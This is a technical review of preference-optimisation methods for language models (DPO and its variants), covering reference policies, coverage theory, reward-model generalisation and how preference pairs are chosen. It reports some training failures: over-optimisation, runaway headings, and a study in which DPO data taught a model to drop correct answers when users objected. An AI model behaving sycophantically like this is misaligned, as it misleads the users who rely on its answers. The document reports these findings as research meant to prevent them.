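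Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with the KL penalty, but with the entropy bonus the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models quickly over-optimised at that rate. Both were stable at a tenth of that rate. The 1-billion-parameter model then improved on its starting point, but it did equally well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at all six strengths of the bonus, even at a twentieth of the original learning rate. Entropy rose in the runs that failed and fell in the stable ones.

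When a policy drifts from its reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus may instead reward the drift, because it grows when the policy gives its own responses lower probabilities, whether or not those responses are sensible.

To test this explanation, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus and left everything else unchanged. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at moderate strengths, which suggests that the entropy term had contributed to the failure. Neither this change nor much tighter limits on each update prevented the failure in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each configuration with only one random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance.

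In offline training, the fixed responses and SimPO's target margin, γ, only partly replace the restraint that a reference provides. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia-1B with SimPO on the same summarisation task, the model over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with every γ they tried, and larger values made the over-optimisation worse. The model performed well at a fifth of that learning rate. A developer who trains without a reference should therefore tune the learning rate before γ.

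## Deciding whose responses to compare

DPO learns about quality only from the two responses in each preference pair, so the choice of who or what writes them affects how well that learning applies to other responses the policy might produce. A reference and a suitable β limit how far the policy moves, but they add no information about responses that nobody compared.

### Three distributions

A DPO run involves three distributions over responses: the response source μ(y|x), the reference policy π_ref(y|x), and the policy in training π_θ(y|x).

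The policy being trained, the reference policy and the source of the responses are the same model only if the developer samples the pairs from the starting model and uses that model as the reference, and only until the first update changes the policy. With a public dataset, the source of the responses differs from the other two from the start.

| Response source | What it usually covers well | What it often misses |
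|---|---|---|
| The starting model | Responses the policy is likely to write, including its usual mistakes | Good responses that the model rarely writes |
| Other models | Better answers and a wider range of styles | The policy's own mistakes and wording |
| People | Knowledge and judgement that the models lack | The policy's own mistakes and wording |

If the starting model answers a certain kind of question well 1% of the time, and developers sample two responses per prompt, only about 2% of the pairs will contain a good answer. A stronger model or a human expert can supply a good answer for every prompt, but the policy may then never learn which of its own responses are poor. Developers can also combine sources within a pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) analyses a setting in which annotators or a stronger model write the chosen responses and the policy in training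 writes the rejected ones.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage by how much more likely a response is under a policy than under the response source. They assume that the source is also the reference. Global coverage then requires

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

"Every policy" can include one that always gives the same response. The reference must then give each response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. A language model can meet this condition only if C_glo is enormous. If a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −1 per token, its probability is e^−200, and C_glo must be at least 7 × 10⁸⁶.

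Local coverage applies the same kind of limit, C_ε, only to policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε. This constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be very large. For example, if a policy gives a response a probability of 1% and the reference gives it about 2 in 100 billion, the ratio is 485 million. The policy's KL divergence can still be only 0.19, because the policy seldom produces that response.

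### A response outside the pairs

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show what can happen without global coverage. The reference covers only two of them. To put numbers on their example, suppose the reference gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of zero. Suppose also that the rewards of y₁ and y₂ are 1 and 0, that β is 1, and that all the pairs compare y₁ with y₂.

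| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy with a small leak | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Policy with a large leak | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1 |

The last three policies have the same DPO loss, because the pairs determine only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. Both leaking policies sometimes produce a response that the reference never does, so their KL divergence from the reference is infinite and their score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. If the reference gave y₃ a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, the policy with the small leak would have a KL divergence of about 1.8, compared with 0.11 for the best policy.

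Song and colleagues prove their result under a condition more favourable to DPO than its loss. They require the implicit reward, after subtracting the constant for the prompt, to closely match the true reward for each of the two covered responses, as well as the difference between those rewards. This rules out the large leak but not the small one, where each implicit reward is only 0.1 too low. With β at 0.1, the same error would allow 63% of the probability to move to y₃.

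They use this example to argue that global coverage is necessary for DPO. The proof shows that a policy can fit the covered responses almost perfectly and still fail badly. Gopalan and colleagues point out that it doesn't show training would select that policy. A real training run starts from the reference policy, so the result also depends on the path training takes from there.

### Why RLHF needs less coverage

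The reward model in RLHF is trained on the same pairs, so it has no data on y₃ either. It may score y₃ too highly, but developers normally clip or rescale rewards, which limits the error. If the policy begins to produce y₃, the KL penalty on the policy's own samples also pushes its probability back down.

Together, these limits bound the policy's distance from the reference. Suppose every learned reward r̂ lies between −R and R. The best policy for that reward is π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z, so its KL divergence is

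KL = E_π[ r̂/β ] − log Z

Here log Z is at least the average of r̂/β over responses from the reference, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The divergence is therefore at most the difference between two averages of r̂/β, which gives

KL ≤ 2R/β

With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20. DPO has no such guarantee, because nothing limits its implicit reward on responses outside the pairs.

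Song and colleagues turn this difference into bounds on how far each method falls short of the best score on the RLHF objective, J:

DPO: J(π∗) − J(π) = O( C_glo·√ε_DPO )

RLHF: J(π∗) − J(π) = O( C_local·√ε_RM )

The two ε terms are the mean squared errors of the implicit reward and the reward model on responses from the reference. C_local is the local coverage constant for policies with a KL divergence up to 2R/β. The proof first bounds the shortfall by the error in reward differences between the best policy's responses and the trained policy's. Training controls that error only on the reference's responses, and moving to the two policies' responses can multiply it by the coverage constant.

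Because C_local is never larger than C_glo, the RLHF bound is at least as good when the reward errors are equal. It can still be too loose to be useful, since the earlier example showed that two policies can differ greatly even when the KL divergence between them is modest. The advantage also depends on the reference having written the responses. If GPT-4 and other models wrote them, the KL penalty still keeps the policy near the starting model, whose responses may be very different from the ones people compared. The reward model could then be inaccurate even where the penalty is small.

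### Why full coverage is not enough

Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO if the error ε_DPO is small. Gopalan and colleagues reply with their three-response example, in which uneven pair counts led DPO to lower the expected reward even though a uniform reference covered every response.

The two results are compatible because good coverage limits how much a reward error can grow on new responses, but cannot make the error small if the policy cannot express the reward. In that example, C_glo is only 3, but DPO's implicit rewards are about (1, −1, 0) when the true rewards are (1, 2, 0). Even after the best constant shift, the mean squared error is 2. The bound therefore allows a shortfall on the order of 3 × √2, or about 4, although the true rewards differ by at most 2.

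### When DPO can raise a good response it has never seen

A language model almost never repeats a 200-token training response word for word, so DPO would be of little use if it changed the probabilities of only the exact responses in its data. Any general improvement must come through the parameters that different responses share.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that describes each response by two features:

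y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½), y₃ = (0, 1)

The policy multiplies these features by two trainable weights to produce a logit, the number that a softmax converts into a probability. The reference gives each response a probability of one third, and the pairs compare only y₁ and y₂. Let the true reward weights be (1, 10), so that the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as (10, 1), which would make y₃ the worst response and reverse the result it describes.)

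The change in features from y₁ to y₂ is the same as from y₂ to y₃, so a policy that raises the logit of y₂ by 4.5 relative to y₁ must also raise the logit of y₃ by 4.5 relative to y₂. With β at 1, exact training gives the three responses probabilities of 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. Both responses in the data become less likely, and the best response, which is not in the data, receives nearly all the probability. The data cover every direction in the feature space even though they leave out y₃.

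This extrapolation is correct because the true reward follows the same features. Suppose instead that y₁ is a short answer, y₂ a fuller one and y₃ a very long one, and that labellers prefer y₂ to y₁ but dislike y₃. If it were trained only on the comparison between y₁ and y₂, the same policy would still learn that longer is better and move almost all its probability to y₃.

In a larger simulation, Song and colleagues used 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 pairs from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning raised the best response's probability while lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data.

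### Do unseen responses stay where they are?

A theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues appears to rule this out. It states that a gradient step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a response that appears in no pair. A softmax over three responses, with a separate logit for each, is enough to test this claim.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
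| Probabilities before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Logits after | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probabilities after | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The unseen response's logit stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.24 because the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentiated logits, which has grown from 3 to 4.09.

The proof avoids this effect by treating each response's log-ratio between policy and reference as an independent variable. The DPO loss does not contain the log-ratio for an unseen response, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero and the log-ratio does not change. But the log-ratios cannot move independently, because probabilities must add up to 1. The proof also leaves out shared parameters, through which an update to one response directly changes others.

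With separate logits, a small step of size δ changes the unseen response's log-probability by approximately

δ × ( π(rejected) − π(chosen) )

The unseen response loses probability if the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, and gains probability if the rejected one is more likely. Suppose the chosen, rejected and unseen responses start at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Raising the chosen response's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 changes the probabilities to 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38, so the unseen response gains probability even though nobody judged it.

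Song and colleagues saw such a gain in a simulation with 500 responses and no shared features. DPO trained on 10,000 pairs from the first 250 responses, and the average probability of the other 250 rose, although their rewards were random. This result must depend on details of the set-up, because if all logits start equal and each step raises one compared response's logit exactly as much as it lowers another's, the unseen responses can only lose probability as a group. A different starting policy or an optimiser that scales each parameter's update separately could reverse this.

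Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that a dataset should include responses of the quality the developer wants. This advice does not depend on the theorem. DPO can make good unseen responses more probable, but only if the network generalises in the right direction. Including some of these responses in the pairs provides labels to check that direction against.

### A penalty on the policy's own samples

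Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation to stop probability from leaking to unusual responses. They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to the method of the same name that clips reference margins. It minimises

DPO loss + λ·KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples new responses from the policy to prompts in the dataset, and compares each response's probability under the policy and the reference. A simple reinforcement learning update lowers the probability of responses that the policy makes much more likely than the reference does. This requires sampling, but no new labels, reward model or critic.

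In theory, keeping the KL divergence below 2R/β gives DPO the same local-coverage bound as RLHF, but developers don't know the right limit and have to tune λ. Song and colleagues tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with two Pythia models and three random seeds, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
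| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The hybrid method improved the summaries while keeping both models closer to the reference. The method also limited the continued drift that the researchers saw with DPO when they extended training of the 2.8B model to five passes over the data. Its win rates were still lower than those PPO achieved in an earlier study with a similar set-up.

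They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after the hybrid method. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid model scored 8.09. These runs also included a penalty on the length of new responses, so the KL term may not account for the whole difference.

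Sampling makes training slower. The summarisation runs took four to five hours instead of one to two, and the chat run took 18 hours instead of three. The penalty also discourages unusual responses whether they are excellent or terrible, so it protects against the effects of poor coverage but does not improve the coverage.

### A penalty on large probability ratios

The chi-squared penalty in χPO protects against poor coverage without new samples. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, this penalty changes DPO's implicit reward from β·log z to

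β·( z + log z ), where z = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, so the policy can still represent a reward as it does in DPO. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under χPO can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, whereas the KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

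The paper demonstrates the difference with four responses and n preference pairs (n = 10 in the table). The reference policy gives the rare responses B and C a probability of 1/(2n) each, so there is a 12% chance that neither appears in any pair. In that case, the data don't show which of the two is good, and the trained policy may favour the wrong one.

| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | χPO, β = 0.1 |
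|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Expected true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

With the same wrong reward, DPO at β = 0.1 gives C almost all the probability, while χPO still mostly produces A, the dependable response. A larger β nearly removes the difference between the two methods here, but it also leaves more probability on D, which the data correctly show to be bad. This trade-off gets worse for DPO as the dataset grows. To avoid favouring C, DPO has to keep β above about 1/(2·log n), which falls very slowly as n grows. χPO can reduce β in proportion to 1/√n and so learn more from the additional pairs.

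χPO's guarantee depends on single-policy coverage, which is the average of π/π_ref over responses from a comparison policy π. In the example, coverage is 2 for a policy that always gives A and 20 for one that always gives B. χPO's shortfall against the comparison policy is at most proportional to √(coverage/n). *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to preference labels that are corrupted or have noise added for privacy.

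DPO+SFT, which adds supervised training on good responses, also fails on the same construction. Its guarantee assumes that mixing the probabilities of any two available policies gives another available policy, which is not true of a set of language models with one architecture. χPO does not need that assumption, but it assumes that the policy can express the best solution and that the reference wrote the responses. The best β also depends on a coverage value that developers do not know, and the constants in χPO's guarantee grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

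### Judging unfamiliar responses

Penalties reduce the harm when a method misjudges a new response, but a method that judges new responses well needs them less. PPO still beat Song and colleagues' hybrid method, and they suggest this may be because the reward model generalises better.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with separately trained reward models. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets, and measured how often each kind of reward ranked the preferred response higher. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and up to 7%.

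Datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. To test new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B answer them, and GPT-4 labelled the pairs. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The separate reward model did better in both tests, though both used only Gemma-2B.

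An earlier result from Rafailov and colleagues points the other way, since DPO beat PPO on news articles both with and without randomness in sampling. However, they compared summaries rather than the accuracy of rewards, and poor optimisation can make a policy fail even when its reward model is accurate.

The newer study by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, gives a more precise account. They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, starting from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested three kinds of data:

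| Test data | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | Separate reward model usually better |
| The same kind of responses, paraphrased or translated | Separate reward model usually better |
| Mathematics and code | Implicit reward about equal or better |

The implicit reward's main weakness is therefore familiar content in different words, rather than unfamiliar content in general. A separate reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and two responses with the same meaning often have similar representations. The implicit reward instead adds up changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that raising the implicit reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

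They also test another explanation for the gap, which is that DPO's policy must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while making correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. If the starting model almost never produces a correct answer, the trained model may still almost never do so.

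An experiment with Pythia-1B supports the proof. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of pairs and the separate reward model in 98.0%, but the DPO-trained policy could not generate any correct routes. This result weakens the argument that the implicit reward judges responses less well because writing them is harder than judging them, although the experiment did not compare how many examples each method needs.

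The sensitivity to wording matters when another model or a person writes the pairs, because the policy may express the same ideas in its own words, where the implicit reward is less reliable. Before choosing a source, a developer can check for this by training on a small sample of pairs, paraphrasing both responses in some held-out pairs, and measuring how much less accurate the implicit reward is on the paraphrases than on the originals. If accuracy falls sharply, adding labelled responses from the starting model would train the policy on preferences expressed in wording it is likely to use.

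## Pairing the responses: quality, gap and selection

After collecting responses, a developer selects two for each prompt, one as the chosen response and one as the rejected. Researchers disagree about what makes a good pair. Some experiments suggest that the quality of the chosen response matters most, but in others a model improved after training on pairs in which both responses were worse than its own.

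### The ratio that DPO learns

Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt follow a distribution π_w and the rejected ones a distribution π_l. Pan, Cai and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

The proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. The Bradley–Terry model then holds with log(π_w/π_l) as each response's score, which DPO treats as the reward.

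The formula shows how changing only the rejected responses can change the model. Suppose there are four possible responses, A to D, the reference is uniform and β is 1. The chosen response is A, B, C or D with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 respectively, and these stay fixed throughout.

| Rejected responses (A, B, C, D) | Trained policy (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.01, 0.05 |
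| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.05, 0.01 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.71, 0.04, 0.04 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

The rejected responses in the first two rows differ greatly, but only in how often C and D appear. Both are rare among the chosen responses, so the policy hardly changes between the rows. Pan, Cai and colleagues use a case like this to argue that the quality of the rejected responses often matters little. In the third row, A is also common among the rejected responses, and B becomes the most likely response. In the last row, the chosen and rejected distributions are identical, so DPO learns nothing. A smaller β exaggerates these effects. With β at 0.1, A would have a probability of 0.90 in the first row, and B would have almost all the probability in the third.

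It is reasonable to assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. The assumption fails when a judge compares two responses and labels the better one as chosen, which is the more common procedure. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and Bradley–Terry labellers compare each pair equally often. DPO can recover the true gaps of 1 between adjacent rewards, but the ratio formula gives gaps of 1.42, so the formula is only a rough guide for judged pairs.

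### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues tested the effect of response quality on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They ranked five responses to each prompt with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, then trained on different combinations of them. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

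| Chosen over rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 19.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response adds 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one shifts the result by at most 2.9 points. However, a better chosen response also widens the gap to the worst response. To separate the effects of quality and gap, the researchers built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, including two that kept the same chosen responses but paired them with different rejected ones.

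| Dataset | Average score of chosen | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Higher quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Lower quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Lower quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

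A wider gap adds only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other when the chosen responses are identical, while better chosen responses add 8.7 and 7.1 points when the gaps are similar. The benefit of better chosen responses is smaller outside open-ended chat. It is 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The experiment does not cover nearly tied pairs. If the reward model's scores behave like Bradley–Terry rewards, judges would prefer the chosen response about 79% of the time even at the smallest average gap, 1.34. The results therefore suggest that widening an already clear gap does little, but not that a gap is unnecessary.

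The researchers also prove that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO's performance in one special case, where those responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When β is small, all pairs have weights near 0.5. The rejected responses then have almost no average effect, because the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. Training is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8.

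### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better ones. They first tested this with the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised training on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO training on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Training on the reversed pairs instead reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1.

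The model had learned from DPO to add headings, and nothing in the pairs limited how many it added. The same extrapolation can be useful when the preferred and rejected responses differ in quality.

For a full-scale test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and the prompts in Tülu 3's preference dataset. They took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected one from the next smaller model in the same family, without anyone judging the responses. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

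| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several models | 63.0 |

The best result is not clear evidence of learning from weak responses, because Qwen 2.5 3B matched the starting model on average and far outscored it on the MATH benchmark, by 63.1 to 31.2. The 1.5B model is a better test because it scored 11 points below the model it helped to improve. In an earlier experiment with responses from older, weaker models, DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 64.5, while supervised training on the chosen responses reduced it to 56.1.

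Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they reached the starting model's level, but made little difference beyond it.

Two pairings made the model being trained worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than what the model being trained writes, because it then learns to avoid good responses.

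They also analyse a simple classifier trained to prefer one teacher's labels over another's. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the correct classifier, with 1 as a perfect match. Training can improve the student if

(α_c − α_r)·(1 − α₀²) > α₀·s

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors. With many parameters, s is usually close to zero for randomly chosen teachers, so even two poor teachers can help. But the benefit shrinks as the student improves. The factor 1 − α₀² is 0.75 when α₀ is 0.5 and only 0.10 when α₀ is 0.95, so a strong student is more easily harmed by teachers whose differences reinforce its errors.

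### Can both results hold?

Pan, Cai and colleagues say it is unreasonable to expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. Their formula implies such a limit when β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, because the trained policy then equals π_w, the distribution of chosen responses. In other cases the trained policy can do better than the chosen responses.

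The ratio formula predicts delta learning. Suppose a model answers well 70% of the time, the source of the chosen responses 50% of the time and the source of the rejected ones 30%. Good answers are then 5/3 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and bad answers are 5/7 times as common. With β at 1, DPO multiplies the model's odds of a good answer by the ratio of these two factors, 7/3, which raises its success rate from 70% to 84%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses would pull it towards 50%.

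The two studies still conflict over how much the chosen responses matter once they are better than the model's own. Both started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model does not explain the difference. The benchmarks might explain it, since Pan, Cai and colleagues saw their largest gains on AlpacaEval, which scores answers by a judge's preference, while most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks have definite answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues also used a reward model to pick the best response to each prompt, whereas Geng and colleagues compared whole models without selecting individual responses. The reward model may favour the same kinds of answers as the AlpacaEval judge.

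An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same starting model on chosen responses that are worse than, equal to or better than its own, with both small and large gaps between chosen and rejected responses at each level. Each condition would need responses from several models, so that the chosen response can't be identified by one model's style. If very good chosen responses raised the chat scores but not the others, both studies would be right about what they measured.

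### Differences other than quality

When one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, DPO learns from every difference between them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, identifies the chosen response. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's responses and p_r of the rejected model's, a guess based on it alone is correct with probability

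½ + ½·|p_c − p_r|

When the larger model's response is always chosen over the smaller model's, style alone can often identify the chosen response. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, picking the response with bullet points, and picking at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't help, because every new pair compares the same two models in the same order. When a judge chooses between responses from many models, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so many of these differences in style cancel out.

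To test the effect, Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge labelled them. They kept the prompts but had fixed pairs of models write new responses. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, from 38.8, while training on the new responses lowered it by 0.1 on average. They also trained six other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data improved the average score of all six, but pairs that preferred Qwen3-4B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's made half of them worse.

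The two responses in a fixed pair were easy to tell apart. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. Length cannot fully explain the poor results, because fixed pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such bias and still performed poorly. On mathematics prompts, however, a simple classifier using only formatting separated the responses of one pair of OLMo 2 models fairly well and those of another pair of models perfectly.

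Curci and colleagues could not remove these differences directly, so they increased the number of models to nine, still without a judge. This improved results for three of the four models they trained. Gemma2-2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The gains remained well below those from the original dataset, so variety explains only part of the advantage of judged pairs.

These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' test on the larger OLMo 2 7B, where pairs with a Qwen 2.5 3B response chosen over a 1.5B response gave an average of 55.0 and OLMo 2's judged pairs gave 54.8. The studies used different generators, starting models and benchmarks, and neither separates the effects of these differences. A developer who wants to avoid the cost of a judge should first compare the two kinds of pairs in a small run.

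DPO can train in unwanted differences between the models that wrote the responses, even when those differences aren't visible in the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives a correct answer and then changes it when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. About half of the DPO data consisted of pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and Qwen3-32B gives in to the user 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped.

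The ratio formula can also be applied to behaviour. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two generators showed the behaviour explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Yet the Olmo 3 dataset contains almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gives in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. Developers would not have found the problem by reading the pairs, but they can measure how often each generator shows an unwanted behaviour before using its responses.

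It can also be unclear which difference between the two responses helps. In an experiment in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Nemotron-4B wrote both responses to 3,500 mathematics problems, and Nemotron-8B trained on the pairs. Nemotron-8B's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, regardless of whether each response was right or wrong. Even pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one helped slightly. The correctness of the final answer was therefore not the main source of the gain, and some of the gain may have come from further training alone.

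### Selecting from several responses

A developer who samples several responses to each prompt and scores them can pair the best response with either the worst or a random one of the others. The table compares these two rules, assuming that quality follows a normal distribution and the scores are accurate. All values are in standard deviations.

| Responses per prompt | Quality of the chosen response above average | Gap to the worst | Gap to a random other |
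|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 1.88 |

Both rules select the same chosen response, so they differ only in the gap between it and the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues found that a wider gap adds little when the chosen responses are identical. This fits their report that Khaki and others compared the two rules in 2024 and found similar results on several tasks. Sampling more responses probably helps mainly by improving the chosen one.

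Developers can also discard pairs with a small gap, which removes many unreliable labels. At a reward gap of 0.2, for example, a Bradley–Terry labeller prefers the weaker response 45% of the time. Earlier studies differ on whether to aim for the largest gap or a moderate one. The plateau that Geng and colleagues found suggests setting a minimum gap without trying to widen it further. Any filter also changes the distribution of pairs, which affects the result when the policy cannot express the reward.

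### Spending a limited labelling budget

One argument for comparing responses of similar quality when labels are expensive is that each label gives more information about the reward gap. If judges prefer one response with probability p, this information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for equally good responses, 0.10 for a reward gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pair closely matched in quality is informative only if the two responses would change the model's parameters in different ways. Two paraphrases of the same answer have similar rewards, but comparing them teaches the model little.

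This advice does not contradict delta learning. Delta learning labels the larger model's response as the better one, so a wide gap makes the label more reliable. But a developer who pays for judgements gains little from asking which of two obviously unequal responses is better.

PILAF applies this idea when a partly trained policy is available. Half of its pairs are ordinary samples from the policy. For the other half, it samples the two responses from modified versions of the policy, with token logits of

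(1 + β)·policy − β·reference and (1 − β)·policy + β·reference

The first version exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the second partly reverses them. Before any training the policy and reference are identical, so PILAF has no effect in the first round. A PILAF pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary pair but needs no extra labels.

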